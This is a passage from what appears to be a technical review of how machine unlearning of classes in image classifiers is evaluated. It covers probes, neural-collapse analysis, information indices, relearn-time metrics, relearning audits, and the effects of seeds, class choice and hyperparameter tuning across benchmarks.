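A successful probe therefore counts against a method only by the amount it exceeds the retrained baseline. By this measure, random labels and SalUn clearly fail on CIFAR-10, exceeding the baseline by about 15 points when one class is forgotten and by more than 22 when three are. SCRUB and NegGrad+ are below the baseline for one class and above it for three. When ten CIFAR-100 classes are forgotten, every method in the table is above the baseline, but NegGrad+ only by 1.4 points.

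The probe is no use for measuring forgetting of a single CIFAR-100 class. The retrained model scores 85.2%, higher than every unlearning method and even the original model. This is probably because the original network fitted its training images very closely, so its representations of test images are less tidy than those the probe was trained on. Neither the training nor the test images of the forgotten class were used to train the retrained network, so what the probe learns from one set carries over to the other. The averages cover only five classes, and the retrained model's probe accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.9 points across them.

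The centre test does better in this case. Random labels scores 87.2% and SalUn 85.6%, compared with 70.4% for the retrained model, so both methods keep the forgotten class in a tighter group than retraining does.

Baselines from different papers are not interchangeable. For one CIFAR-10 class on ResNet-18, Gao and colleagues measured a probe accuracy of 77.4% on the retrained model, while Yong and colleagues measured 45.1%. Jeon and colleagues trained a new final layer on 2% of the data, which reached at most 41% on a retrained network but over 82% after Bad Teacher, SalUn or random labels. The number of labelled images, the length of the probe's training and the pretraining can all affect the result. A method with a probe accuracy of 60% would look better than retraining in Gao and colleagues' paper but worse in the other two.

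### How the final layer hides a class

Gao and colleagues also use neural collapse, a pattern that appears in classifiers after long training, to explain how forget accuracy can fall to zero while the representations stay grouped. In this pattern, the representations of each class contract towards their centre, the centres spread out as evenly as possible, and the row of W for each class points in the same direction as that class's centre. With four classes, the centres would form the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

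Suppose the network has collapsed in this way and the centres do not move during unlearning. Gao and colleagues then work out which final layer the negative-gradient method (with a retain term) would settle on. For the forgotten class k, the new row is

w_k = −(1 − γ) μ_k, with γ between 0 and 1

The row for the forgotten class k points directly away from the class it used to detect. Each retained class i gets a row proportional to αμ_i + βμ_k, with α and β between 0 and 1, so it still points mostly towards its own centre but leans towards that of class k. An image of class k then has the worst possible match with its own row and a better one with every other row, so forget accuracy is zero even though φ has not changed.

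Measurements on real networks fit the theory, although the centres shift a little. After unlearning on CIFAR-10, the rows of the retained classes still matched their centres, while the forgotten class's row had turned well away from its centre. When the random-labels method removed airplanes, forget accuracy fell to nearly zero within the first few updates, and the probe and centre accuracies hardly changed for the rest of the run.

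The theory also fits the earlier finding that changing only the final layer can score about as well as changing the whole network. On one CIFAR-10 class, random labelling brought forget accuracy to zero either way, and retain accuracy was 93.4% when only the final layer was changed and 92.9% when the whole network was.

### Measuring information layer by layer

A probe on the last representation tests only that layer. Jeon and colleagues examine several depths with the information difference index (IDI). Let Y be 1 if an image belongs to the forgotten class and 0 otherwise, and let Z_ℓ be the activations at layer ℓ. The mutual information I(Z_ℓ; Y) measures how much knowing those activations reduces uncertainty about Y.

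Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so Jeon and colleagues estimate it. They freeze the network up to layer ℓ, replace everything after it with fresh layers of the same design, and train those to match each image to its value of Y. The better the match, the higher the estimate. The index then compares the unlearned model (u) with the retrained model (r) and the original (o):

IDI = Σ_ℓ [ I(Z_ℓᵘ; Y) − I(Z_ℓʳ; Y) ] / Σ_ℓ [ I(Z_ℓᵒ; Y) − I(Z_ℓʳ; Y) ]

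A score of 0 means the network contains as much information about the forgotten class as the retrained model does, and 1 means as much as the original. A negative score means the method removed more than retraining would. The formula already subtracts the retrained baseline. Head distillation scores 1 because it leaves all the layers before the head unchanged.

| Method | IDI, one CIFAR-10 class, ResNet-18 | IDI, five ImageNet-1K classes, ResNet-50 |
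|---|---|---|
| Bad Teacher | 1.014 | 1.152 |
| SalUn | 0.936 | 0.343 |
| Random labels | 0.830 | 1.002 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.671 | 0.102 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 0.293 | 0.239 |
| SCRUB | −0.056 | 0.517 |
| COLA | 0.010 | 0.040 |

On CIFAR-10, the results agree with the probes. SalUn and random labels leave most of the information in place, and SCRUB is close to retraining. The ranking is different on ImageNet-1K, where fine-tuning moves close to the target and SCRUB leaves about half of the excess information.

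Jeon and colleagues' own method, COLA, first trains the network to pull the images of each retained class into tight clusters, without using the forget set, so that images of the forgotten class fall into other classes' clusters. It then fine-tunes the whole network on the retain set. COLA's scores are the most consistent in the table, but Jeon and colleagues designed it to remove the kind of information that the index measures.

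The index adds up differences that can be positive or negative, so a method that leaves too much information at one depth and too little at another could score zero without matching the retrained model at any depth. Jeon and colleagues also publish the curves for the separate layers, which are a safer guide than the total.

### Tests for single records

IDI and CKA describe a whole forget set, whereas a deletion request may cover only a few records. Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, propose tests that start from one record at a time. Their measure M₂ takes the cosine similarity between a record's representations in the unlearned and retrained models, and compares forget records with retained ones:

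M₂ = mean similarity over the forget set − median similarity over the retain set

Zero means the unlearned model matches the retrained one equally well on both sets. A negative value means it matches less well on the forget set, which Cosma and Finke interpret as a leftover trace. Unlike CKA, cosine similarity changes when one network's representations rotate, so the original and retrained models must start from the same random seed.

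The main experiments use ten datasets of tables, such as bank and medical records, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the records chosen at random as the forget set. Four methods passed the usual output tests on average. M₂ was negative in all 12 combinations of method and forget-set size, and significantly so in ten. But the differences were tiny, around 0.001 to 0.005, and they depend on whether the formula uses the median or the mean. In a simpler significance test that pools all the runs, all 12 were significant with the median. When Cosma and Finke used the mean instead, only three were significant and five changed sign. This is weak evidence for a trace, and Cosma and Finke say they show no exploitable risk for a classifier that reveals only its outputs.

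A second measure, M₄, needs no retrained model. It takes the similarity between each forget record and its closest retained record, then ranks it against the similarity between each retained record and its own closest retained neighbour. A rank of 0.50 means that the forget record is typical of the retained records on this measure. A higher rank is supposed to indicate memorisation, and a lower rank is supposed to indicate that unlearning has pushed the record too far away.

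On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, when the forget set was 5% of 10,000 images, M₄ was about 0.50 before any unlearning. On ResNet-18, NegGrad+ and SCRUB pushed it far below that, with NegGrad+ reaching values between 0.03 and 0.16. The methods seem to have created an anomaly where there was none. For a network that classified faces by gender, where the forget set held all the photographs of certain people, M₄ started between 0.73 and 0.94, and no method brought it to 0.50.

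The face test is the closest of these to class forgetting, but 0.50 would probably be the wrong target for a whole class. In a network retrained without deer, the nearest retained neighbour of a deer may be a horse, while most horses have another horse nearby. Perfect forgetting would then give a rank below 0.50. In the tests on tabular data, M₄ also deviated from 0.50 on the same datasets for the retrained models as for the unlearned ones. M₄ should therefore be compared with the retrained model's score, as should a probe's result.

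### Methods that change the representation

Some newer methods try to change φ or its output, not just the final layer. Gao and colleagues do so by tying the final layer to the representations. At the start of each epoch, they take each class's centre, subtract the overall average, scale the result to length one, and use it as that class's row of W. The rows then stay fixed while an existing unlearning method changes φ. Because the method can't turn a row away from its class, it has to move the images' representations.

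Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, use the geometry of neural collapse. If w is the forgotten class's row in W, they multiply every representation by

P = I − wwᵀ / ‖w‖²

which removes the component along w and leaves the rest alone. In a fully collapsed network, this sends the forgotten class's centre to the origin. The remaining centres stay evenly spread, as the three other corners of a tetrahedron form an equilateral triangle when viewed along the line from the fourth. Le and colleagues prove that this arrangement is optimal for classifying the retained classes, under the assumption of collapse and some conditions on the data. POUR-P applies only the projection. POUR-D goes on to train φ, using just the forget set, to reproduce the projected representations.

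The proof concerns how well the network classifies the remaining classes, and does not guarantee that a probe will fail. Even in the ideal case, the forgotten class sits at the origin while every other class sits at a corner. A probe can identify every image by giving the forgotten class a moderate constant score, which is higher than the other classes' scores at the origin and lower than the correct class's score at each corner. A network retrained without airplanes would be more likely to scatter airplane images among the ships and birds.

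Le and colleagues also propose a score that takes the harmonic mean of CKA on the forget and retain sets. Using Yong and colleagues' figures for similarity to the retrained models, the score is 0.71 for the original model, 0.74 for POUR-P and 0.86 for the control. A model that has unlearned nothing therefore already achieves most of the control's score. On forget-set CKA alone, POUR-P reaches 0.627 and POUR-D 0.630, closing between a fifth and a quarter of the gap between the original model and the control.

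Lee, Park and colleagues remove more than one direction in *ESC*. They collect the representations of all the forget images, use singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of them, and delete the leading few per cent. The refined version, ESC-T, learns which entries within those directions to delete. Lee and colleagues tested both versions on AllCNN, a small convolutional network, with one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes removed.

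The table compares these methods with the original and retrained models from the same tests. The probe figures for ESC and POUR were measured on the forget set, and those for the class-centre methods were measured on test images.

| Method, one CIFAR-10 class | Probe, original model | Probe, retrained model | Probe, unlearned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| POUR-P | 98.2% | 45.1% | 83.4% |
| POUR-D | 98.2% | 45.1% | 70.2% |
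| Random labels with class centres | 94.0% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| UNSIR with class centres | 94.0% | 77.4% | 31.2% |
| ESC-T | 98.4% | 41.3% | 29.5% |
| ESC | 98.4% | 41.3% | 8.5% |

None of them matches the baseline. POUR stays well above it, and POUR-D also relearned its class faster than the retrained networks, taking 15 or 16 epochs in two of three runs. ESC and UNSIR with class centres fall far below it. Gao and colleagues write that their class-centre methods consistently get below the retrained model, but random labels with class centres does not do so here. It also still labelled 80.7% of the forgotten class's test images correctly, so it had hardly forgotten the class.

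Lee and colleagues defend going past the baseline. They argue that a user who asks a company to remove some knowledge will not be satisfied if the network can still use it, even if the network could have learned it from the remaining data. Triantafillou and colleagues would separate this aim from untraining, and it makes sense for harmful content. But if the claim is that the network resembles one that never had the data, a probe accuracy of 8.5% is as far off as one of 74%, since both are about 33 points from the retrained model's 41.3%.

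The method in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* also removes directions tied to the forgotten class, taking each layer's depth into account. The paper compares methods by retain and forget accuracy on four datasets. One of its baselines only masks the forgotten class's score at inference. Like hiding, masking leaves every representation intact, so a forget accuracy of zero in that comparison cannot show how deep in the network a removal reached.

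Depth matters because POUR-P, ESC and ESC-T all leave φ unchanged and add a projection after it. This protects a class from someone who receives only the projected representations. But someone who has the full network can skip the projection and recover the original representations, in which the forgotten class is as easy to separate as before.

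## How quickly the class comes back

Someone who has the full network can also continue training it. The relearning test briefly trains an unlearned model on images of the forgotten class, with their original labels. The relearn time is the number of steps until the model passes a chosen threshold. If the model can recognise airplanes again after a few dozen updates, it probably still had most of what it needs to do so.

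A low count means little without a comparison. As the probes showed, a retrained network already has features that suit the missing class, and it may need only a few updates to combine them under a new label. The researcher therefore trains the retrained model on the same images in the same way. Suppose the unlearned model passes the threshold after 40 updates. If the retrained model needs 400, the unlearned model has something the retrained one lacks, but if it needs 45, the quick recovery isn't evidence of incomplete forgetting.

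### The first experiment

Golatkar and colleagues introduced relearn time because several simple methods had done well on accuracy and they doubted that those methods had removed much. They made one network forget the dog class (class 5) of CIFAR-10 and another forget one of the ten celebrities in a set of face images. They then trained each edited network for 50 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.01 and recorded the first epoch in which the loss fell below a fixed threshold. According to the main text, they trained on the forgotten data, but according to the appendix, they used the full dataset. The difference matters because images of other classes keep a network from just predicting "dog" every time.

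All the baselines, including negative gradient and random labels, quickly recovered perfect accuracy on the forget set. Fisher and variational forgetting, the paper's own methods, took longer, with relearn times closer to the retrained network's. Golatkar and colleagues concluded that forgetting requires removing the information from the weights, not just changing the output.

The hiding baseline is almost guaranteed to relearn the forgotten class quickly, though its near-perfect accuracy scores don't measure this. In the appendix's version, the forgotten class keeps an output, but its row of weights is random. The earlier layers are unchanged, so the network only has to fit that one row to representations that already separate dogs from other animals.

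The result for Fisher and variational forgetting is harder to interpret. The noise they add to the weights could delay relearning either by removing information about dogs or by making the network worse in general, and relearn time alone cannot distinguish the two.

*Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes the convention that followed, in which a longer relearn time means better forgetting. The convention sets no upper limit on relearn time, so a method can score better than retraining by producing a network that learns badly.

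### The anamnesis index

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, made the retrained model part of the score. They had also noticed that some unlearned models regain most of their accuracy within a few steps but take very long to regain the last few points. Counting the steps to full recovery would make such a model look as if it had forgotten thoroughly. Their anamnesis index therefore stops counting a little earlier:

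AIN = r(θ_u) / r(θ_r)

Here r is the number of minibatches a model needs to come within α per cent of the original model's accuracy on the forgotten class. They recommend an α of 5 to 10 and use 5. For a CIFAR-10 class that the original model labelled with 87.49% accuracy, the target is about 82% if α is in percentage points, or 83% if it is a proportion of the original accuracy. A very large α would push the index towards 1 for any model, and a very small one would make it unstable.

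They interpret the index as follows:

- Well below 1, the unlearned model relearns faster than the retrained one, so information about the class is still present. Small changes to the final layers, which are easy to reverse, could cause this.
- Close to 1, the two models relearn at the same speed, which is the goal.
- Far above 1, the weights may have changed so much that the unlearning itself is detectable, as in the Streisand effect.

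Chundawat and colleagues tested two methods that use no training images. Min-Max extends UNSIR by generating noise patterns for the retained classes as well. Gated knowledge transfer (GKT) trains a new network to imitate the original on artificial images, and leaves out any image to which the original gives the forgotten class a probability of 1% or more. These are some of their results for one class:

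| Network and dataset | Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Retain accuracy, original model | AIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | Min-Max | 5.11% | 20.48% | 84.05% | 0.11 |
| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | GKT | 0% | 81.97% | 84.05% | 0.81 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | GKT | 0% | 41.32% | 59.80% | 211 |
| ResNet9, CIFAR-10 | GKT | 0% | 56.83% | 84.83% | 212 |
| LeNet, MNIST | Min-Max | 99.37% | 96.96% | 98.15% | 1 |

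A damaged network is not always slow to relearn. On AllCNN, Min-Max ruined the network's accuracy on the other classes, yet the network relearned the forgotten class in about a ninth of the steps that the retrained model needed.

The paper calls some of the larger ratios anomalous and attributes them to the retrained model reaching the target within one epoch. But the unlearned networks still took about 200 times as long as the retrained ones. They were also 18 and 28 points less accurate than the original models on the retained classes, so poor general features are a more likely cause of the slow relearning than unusually thorough forgetting.

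The MNIST result fails in a different way. The index is exactly 1, the ideal value, even though the network still labelled 99.37% of the forgotten class correctly and had nothing to relearn. Both networks probably passed the threshold at the first check. The index is useful only if forget accuracy starts low and the retrained model takes long enough to reach the threshold for a difference to show.

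### Relearning without any images

As with a probe, labelled images of the forgotten class can teach it to the network afresh. *Source-Free Class Relearning*, from September 2026, avoids this with an audit that needs only the unlearned network and the name of the forgotten class. For one CIFAR-10 class, it works like this:

1. Generate random vectors of the same length as a representation and let the final layer label them, until each of the nine retained classes has 500,000.
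2. For each retained class, keep the 500 vectors with the highest confidence and leave their labels unchanged.
3. Also keep the 500 with the lowest confidence, and relabel them as the forgotten class.
4. Freeze φ and train only the final layer on these 9,000 vectors.
5. Measure accuracy on real test images.

Vectors that a network classifies with low confidence tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, and images of a forgotten class often end up there too. After unlearning with Bad Teacher, a ResNet-18 had an average confidence of 96% on retained images it labelled correctly and 26% on images of the forgotten class that it assigned to other classes.

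The paper also analyses a single training step. For a real image with representation z, the forgotten class k leads a retained class j by (w_k − w_j)·z, ignoring the constants in b. If μ_s is the average of the relabelled vectors and μ_z the average representation of real images of class k, one step with learning rate η changes the lead by an average of

η (μ_s · μ_z + r_j)

where r_j is a correction that depends on the network's probabilities. The random vectors therefore don't need to look like real representations. If r_j is small, they only need to point in roughly the same direction on average.

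In practice, this condition does not reliably predict which networks recover. For Bad Teacher on CIFAR-10, μ_s · μ_z was slightly negative for all ten classes, yet most recovered almost completely. This may be because the correction offsets the negative values and because the audit takes many steps rather than one.

### The relearning score

A final layer that labels every image "horse" has perfect accuracy on horses, so the paper's relearning score (RS) also takes the retained classes into account. With accuracies written as fractions, it combines two parts:

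R_f = max(0, forget accuracy after − forget accuracy before)

R_r = 1 − max(0, retain accuracy before − retain accuracy after)

RS = 2 R_f R_r / (R_f + R_r)

"Before" and "after" refer to the relearning step. On a ResNet-18 from which Bad Teacher had removed the horse class, the audit raised forget accuracy from 0% to 99.8% and lowered retain accuracy from 94.62% to 90.02%. This gives an R_f of 0.998, an R_r of 0.954 and a score of 0.98. The retrained model scored 0.49 for the same class, so the difference, ΔRS, is also 0.49. ΔRS measures how much easier the class is to recover after unlearning than after retraining.

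The penalty for harming other classes is mild. A network that recovered the class completely but lost 50 points of retain accuracy would still score 0.67. The paper acknowledges this weakness and reports the accuracies alongside the score.

The table shows forget accuracy before and after the audit, averaged over ten choices of forgotten class. Swin-T is a small transformer that relates image patches within local windows.

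| Model | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Swin-T, CIFAR-10 | Swin-T, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0% → 32.72% | 0% → 22.35% | 0% → 28.80% |
| Bad Teacher | 1.13% → 96.24% | 6.56% → 90.68% | 0.30% → 94.00% |
| DELETE | 0% → 95.19% | 0% → 32.84% | 0% → 96.90% |
| Random labels | 12.84% → 71.57% | 9.63% → 76.98% | 0.10% → 96.40% |
| SalUn | 8.41% → 80.92% | 2.33% → 73.70% | 0% → 39.70% |
| SCRUB | 0% → 33.18% | 0.18% → 25.64% | 0% → 31.00% |
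| NegGrad+ | 0.01% → 23.07% | 0.37% → 33.14% | 0.10% → 2.10% |

Bad Teacher recovers far beyond the retrained baseline in all three columns. On Swin-T with CIFAR-100, it ends 65 points above the retrained model and loses less than two points of retain accuracy during the audit. SCRUB stays within about three points of retraining in every column, which agrees with its probe results on CIFAR-10. DELETE recovers almost completely in two columns but ends only about ten points above the baseline in the third, so a result from one network and dataset may not carry over to another.

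The retrained models' recovery is surprising, because they never trained on the class and the audit contains no images of it. A likely explanation is that the new final layer learns to label anything unfamiliar as the forgotten class. That label would often be correct, because all the other test images belong to classes the network knows. Bad Teacher deliberately makes the network unsure about forget images, which makes them especially easy for this audit to pick out. Bad Teacher's 94% recovery shows that the network treats the forgotten images differently from the rest, and more so than a retrained network would. The unlearning itself may have created that difference, so the result doesn't show that the network still has the features it originally used to recognise the class.

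Deleting the forgotten class's output row doesn't prevent recovery. When the audit added a new row of random weights to the Bad Teacher network that had forgotten horses, forget accuracy reached 98.8%, compared with 98.7% when recovery started from the existing row.

The appendix mentions a held-out validation set for choosing when to stop training the final layer. If that set contains real images of the forgotten class, an attacker without any data might not do as well.

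### How a few real images change the result

The paper also tested the prototypical relearning attack of Ha, Park and Yoon, which builds a typical representation of the forgotten class from five real images and uses it to restore the class's output. On Swin-T with CIFAR-100, the attack brought accuracy to 72.00% for the retrained model and 97.00% for Bad Teacher. Without the retrained model's result for comparison, an unlearning method that reached 72% would appear to have a serious leak.

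On CIFAR-10, the same attack brought the retrained Swin-T to only 2.19%. The original Swin-T models had a retain accuracy of 82.7% on CIFAR-10 but 88.4% on CIFAR-100, even though 100 classes are normally harder to tell apart than 10. The CIFAR-100 networks may have started from pretrained weights and the CIFAR-10 networks from random ones, which would explain both results.

The two attacks can also give opposite results for the same method. After DELETE had removed automobiles and frogs together from a ResNet-18, the audit without images recovered 17.35% accuracy on them, less than the 28.00% it recovered for the retrained model, which suggests that DELETE had erased both classes. But the attack with real images recovered 78.30% for DELETE and 2.80% for the retrained model. The audit assigns uncertain vectors to automobiles or frogs by guesswork, and a wrong assignment can make it fail even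 when the two classes are easy to separate. The paper therefore warns that a failure to relearn does not prove erasure.

### Choices that change the speed

Recovery depends heavily on the kind of random vector used in step 1. In the paper's experiments on the same network, unlearned with Bad Teacher, recovery of the horse class was 98.6% with the original vectors, 88.2% when their negative entries were set to zero, and 0.1% when every entry was replaced with its absolute value. The two altered kinds might seem more realistic, because the representations in a ResNet-18 have no negative entries.

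When the test uses real images, the result depends on the learning rate, the number of images and which layers may change. A higher learning rate usually brings the class back in fewer steps, but it can also damage the rest of the network. With more images, the network can learn more of the class from scratch, which makes it harder to tell recovery from new learning. Retraining only the final layer tests how well the network's existing representations support recognizing the class, while retraining every layer also lets the network build new features.

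Training every layer on the forgotten class alone has another problem, because a network can pass any accuracy threshold by labelling every image as that class. This probably happened to SCRUB in Yong and colleagues' five-image test. Measuring accuracy on the other classes after relearning would show whether it did.

The threshold can also affect the ranking, because one network may reach 50% accuracy first and another 90% first. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) avoids choosing a threshold. It trains a copy of the unlearned model on the forget set for five epochs, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001, and compares the copy's accuracy after each epoch with the retrained model's. Other papers have measured relearn time in seconds, which also depends on the hardware. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) objects that this measure reveals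 little about how the network learns.

As its title suggests, that paper treats a long relearn time as a goal. But relearn time is not an independent check on a method trained to increase it.

### Why slow recovery is weaker evidence

If a network relearns a class much faster than the retrained model does, and its performance on the other classes is intact, it almost certainly retains some information from the forget set. Slow relearning is harder to interpret, because general damage to the network can also cause it. In the comparison by Chundawat and colleagues, Fisher forgetting left an AllCNN with 7.61% accuracy on the retained classes of CIFAR-10, worse than guessing among those nine classes. If such a network were slow to relearn airplanes, that would not be evidence that it had forgotten airplanes in particular.

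A network can also relearn a forgotten class slowly because the class's score starts extremely low, even if its representations are intact. The loss gradient for that score is p − 1, where p is the predicted probability of the class, and its size never exceeds 1. With plain gradient descent, a much lower starting score therefore tends to need more steps to recover. SCRUB can push the probability of the forgotten label many orders of magnitude below the retrained model's, which may slow relearning in this way.

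To check for general damage, one could teach both networks a class that neither has trained on. If the unlearned model also learns that class slowly, its slow recovery of the forgotten class is probably not due to forgetting.

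## How the choice of class, seed and tuning changes the result

Every accuracy in these benchmarks is an estimate from a limited number of photographs. Suppose a network would label 14% of all lamp photographs correctly, which is what the retrained ResNet-18 of Chundawat and colleagues scored on that sub-class. The CIFAR test set has only 100 pictures of lamps. If p is the true accuracy and n the number of test images, the standard error is

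√( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.14 × 0.86 / 100 ) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. By the usual rule of two standard errors, the same network could score anywhere from 7% to 21% on another 100 lamps. A CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images, which lowers the standard error to 1.1 points.

Two methods are normally tested on the same 100 images, so only the images on which they disagree help to show which is better. If neither is better, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either method. Five disagreements would then all favour the same method 6.25% of the time, and six would do so 3.1% of the time. A lead of five points or less on a single class therefore cannot reach the conventional 5% significance level, and a one-point lead may come from a single photograph. A score of zero is also imprecise, because a network that would recognise 3% of all rockets has about a one in twenty chance of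 missing all 100 in the test.

The way a program averages its results can add a small error. Foster and colleagues report that their original ResNet-18 labelled 79.34% of rockets correctly, but 100 images of equal weight can only give a whole-number percentage. The figure fits exactly if the program split the images into batches of 64 and 36, the model labelled 50 and 29 of them correctly, and the program averaged the two batch accuracies. An image in the smaller batch then counts almost twice as much as one in the larger batch. Their other ResNet-18 scores on the five sub-classes, for both the original model and SSD, fit the same pattern. For example, SSD's score of 75.35% on the sea sub-class would correspond to 77 correct images out of 100.

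### Training the same network again

A second source of error is the random seed. Foster and colleagues give a spread for each of their retrained models:

| Forgotten sub-class | ResNet-18, forget accuracy | Vision Transformer, forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 10.74% ± 3.40 | 22.26% ± 8.34 |
| Mushroom | 10.48% ± 2.02 | 26.57% ± 6.41 |
| Lamp | 22.95% ± 4.72 | 34.55% ± 8.62 |
| Baby | 80.03% ± 3.40 | 93.23% ± 1.09 |
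| Sea | 91.47% ± 1.92 | 95.12% ± 0.81 |

The paper does not report how many runs these figures summarise. If they are standard deviations, one retrained Vision Transformer could easily label 14% of rockets correctly and the next could label 31% correctly. An unlearning method that reached 14% would match the first and miss the second by 17 points. Because retraining can produce many different networks, both the target and the method's score are uncertain when a paper trains only one reference network per class.

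All these networks were tested on the same images, so the spread in their results comes from training and doesn't include the sampling error from the choice of test images. Any estimate of how a retrained network would classify new photographs of rockets has to account for both.

SSD's reported spread is 0.00 because the method has no random steps and every run started from the same original model. Its score might change with a different original model, so the zero does not mean that the score is precise.

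### A different class, a different winner

The choice of class can matter far more than the seed. Foster and colleagues removed five CIFAR-100 classes, one at a time, from a Vision Transformer. The retrained model's forget accuracy was zero each time, and the other methods scored as follows:

| Forgotten class | Fine-tuning | Bad Teacher | UNSIR | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 0.46% | 4.20% | 65.32% | 0% |
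| Mushroom | 2.33% | 12.82% | 83.94% | 0% |
| Lamp | 0.36% | 25.25% | 70.86% | 36.89% |
| Baby | 0% | 23.80% | 1.97% | 0% |
| Sea | 0% | 51.13% | 13.95% | 0% |

The paper's main text covers only rocket and mushroom, where Bad Teacher beats UNSIR by more than 60 points. The appendix has the other three classes, and UNSIR wins on two of them, by 22 points on baby and 37 on sea. Averaged over all five, Bad Teacher leads by 24 points, but the classes vary so much that the standard error of this lead is 22 points. Five classes are too few to say which method forgets better on this network.

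Babies and the sea are also the two sub-classes that most resemble the other sub-classes in their superclasses. UNSIR may succeed on them because a network needs little change to mistake a baby for a boy. Bad Teacher did worst on one of the two, so a class that is easy for one method may be hard for another.

### Who chooses the settings

Nearly every method has settings that somebody must choose, such as a learning rate or a number of epochs. SSD has two, α and λ. It first measures how important each weight is to the forget set (I_f) and to the whole training set (I), using the average squared gradient. If I_f is greater than αI, it multiplies the weight by

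min( λI / I_f , 1 )

and otherwise leaves the weight alone. With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight that is 20 times as important to the forget set shrinks to a twentieth of its size, and one that is eight times as important stays the same.

Foster and colleagues found α = 10 and λ = 1 with an automatic search of 50 trials, which they ran only for rocket and for the superclass "Vehicles 2". They then used these values for every CIFAR test on ResNet-18. Rocket is also one of their main test classes, so the other classes are a fairer test of the settings.

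SSD failed on one of those classes, babies. When it removed them from the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, accuracy on the remaining classes fell from 76.38% to 44.05%. Raising α to 20 restored it to 72.98% and kept forget accuracy at zero. The model's owner could have found this fix without a retrained model for comparison, because the damage to the other classes was obvious.

In the CIFAR-20 test, the same settings caused a failure. After SSD, the model labelled only 8.85% of baby images "people", while the retrained model gave that label to 80.03%. Accuracy on the retained images fell by just three points, so an owner with no retrained model for comparison would have had little reason to change α.

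Some benchmarks use the retrained model for tuning. Cadet and colleagues chose each method's settings by minimising four weighted terms. Three are the gaps to the retrained model in retain, forget and validation accuracy, each with a weight of one third. The fourth is the success of a simple membership attack, with a weight of one. The first three terms require the retrained model, which a real owner would not have and which would make unlearning unnecessary.

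Tuning this way still makes sense when comparing methods, because it gives each one the same chance to do well and makes a poor result less likely to come from careless settings. But the scores then show what a method can achieve with ideal guidance, and an owner without a reference should expect worse results.

### Eighteen methods with equal tuning

Cadet and colleagues applied their 18 methods to five image datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of faces. They used ResNet-18 and a small Vision Transformer, in nine combinations of network and dataset, and started from ten original models with different seeds in each. The forget set was always a random 10% of the training images. One of their two main scores adds up three relative errors:

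retention deviation = |RA_u / RA_r − 1| + |FA_u / FA_r − 1| + |TA_u / TA_r − 1|

RA, FA and TA are the retain, forget and test accuracies, u marks the unlearned model and r the retrained one. The other score is indiscernibility, which measures resistance to the membership attack. For each combination, a clustering algorithm sorted the methods into a best, an average and a worst group. The ranking counts how often a method was in the best group:

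| Method | Best group for accuracy, out of 9 | Best group for the attack, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Masked Small Gradients (MSG) | 8 | 9 |
| Convolution Transpose (CT) | 7 | 9 |
| Fine-tuning | 8 | 6 |
| SalUn | 6 | 6 |
| Random labels | 5 | 6 |
| NegGrad+ | 5 | 5 |
| SCRUB | 4 | 5 |
| Bad Teacher | 2 | 4 |
| Negative gradient | 0 | 0 |

MSG and CT come from a public 2023 unlearning competition. MSG resets the weights with the smallest combined gradients on the forget and retain sets, then trains on the retain set. CT swaps rows and columns in the network's convolution filters, then also trains on the retain set.

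Many papers that propose new methods compare them only with fine-tuning, negative gradient and random labels. Cadet and colleagues argue that negative gradient is too weak a baseline because almost every method beats it. They recommend replacing it with NegGrad+ and consider well-tuned fine-tuning a reasonable baseline.

Counting how often a method lands in the best group rewards consistency but hides how badly the method does when it fails. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, MSG's test accuracy was 38%, compared with 55% for the retrained model, but this lowered its count by only one. MSG also never reached the Pareto frontier, the set of methods that no other method beats on both scores at once. Confuse-Finetune-Weaken reached it four times out of nine, more often than any other method.

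Some images were also unusual regardless of the seed. The attack identified 10% of the CIFAR-100 forget images as forget images in all ten retrained ResNet-18 models, although none had trained on them. If each guess were a coin toss, this would happen to about one image in a thousand. A forget set can therefore look easy or hard to forget because of the images it contains.

None of this transfers directly to forgetting a class. Fine-tuning ranks near the top here, but in several class-forgetting tests the model retained much of the class after fine-tuning. The retention deviation cannot be computed for a whole class, because its formula divides by FA_r, which is zero.

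### The same methods with their original settings

*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) tested 23 methods on CIFAR-10 in six situations, using the settings from each method's original paper. This is closer to what an owner could do, but it disadvantages methods developed on other data or networks. MSG and CT did much worse than in the comparison with equal tuning. When the request covered 1,000 images from all classes, test accuracy was 84.20% for MSG and 65.55% for CT, compared with 92.93% for retraining.

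For whole-class forgetting, Li and colleagues removed class 0, the airplanes. Their test accuracy still includes the airplanes, so its ceiling is 90%.

| Method | Forget accuracy | Accuracy on the full test set |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0% | 84.15% |
| SSD | 0% | 83.81% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 83.58% |
| Bad Teacher | 1.50% | 83.68% |
| SalUn | 3.48% | 84.33% |
| CT | 3.42% | 60.92% |
| MSG | 10.50% | 77.31% |
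| UNSIR | 70.46% | 89.21% |
| ℓ1-sparse | 97.00% | 91.78% |

The original network here was far more accurate than the one UNSIR's inventors used, so UNSIR's poor result fits the objection that it works best on undertrained networks. ℓ1-sparse matched the retrained model on a simple attack in Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's tests, but here the network hardly forgot the airplanes, perhaps because the method's settings didn't suit it. The table covers only one class and doesn't report the spread over seeds, so it isn't enough to confirm either explanation.

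Li and colleagues call whole-class and random forgetting the simplest situations, and in their results SSD did much worse when it had to forget only part of a class. It matched retraining almost perfectly when forgetting all 5,000 airplane images. When it had to forget only 1,000 of them, it reduced accuracy on those images to zero, while a model retrained without them labelled 93.40% of them correctly because it had learned from the other 4,000.

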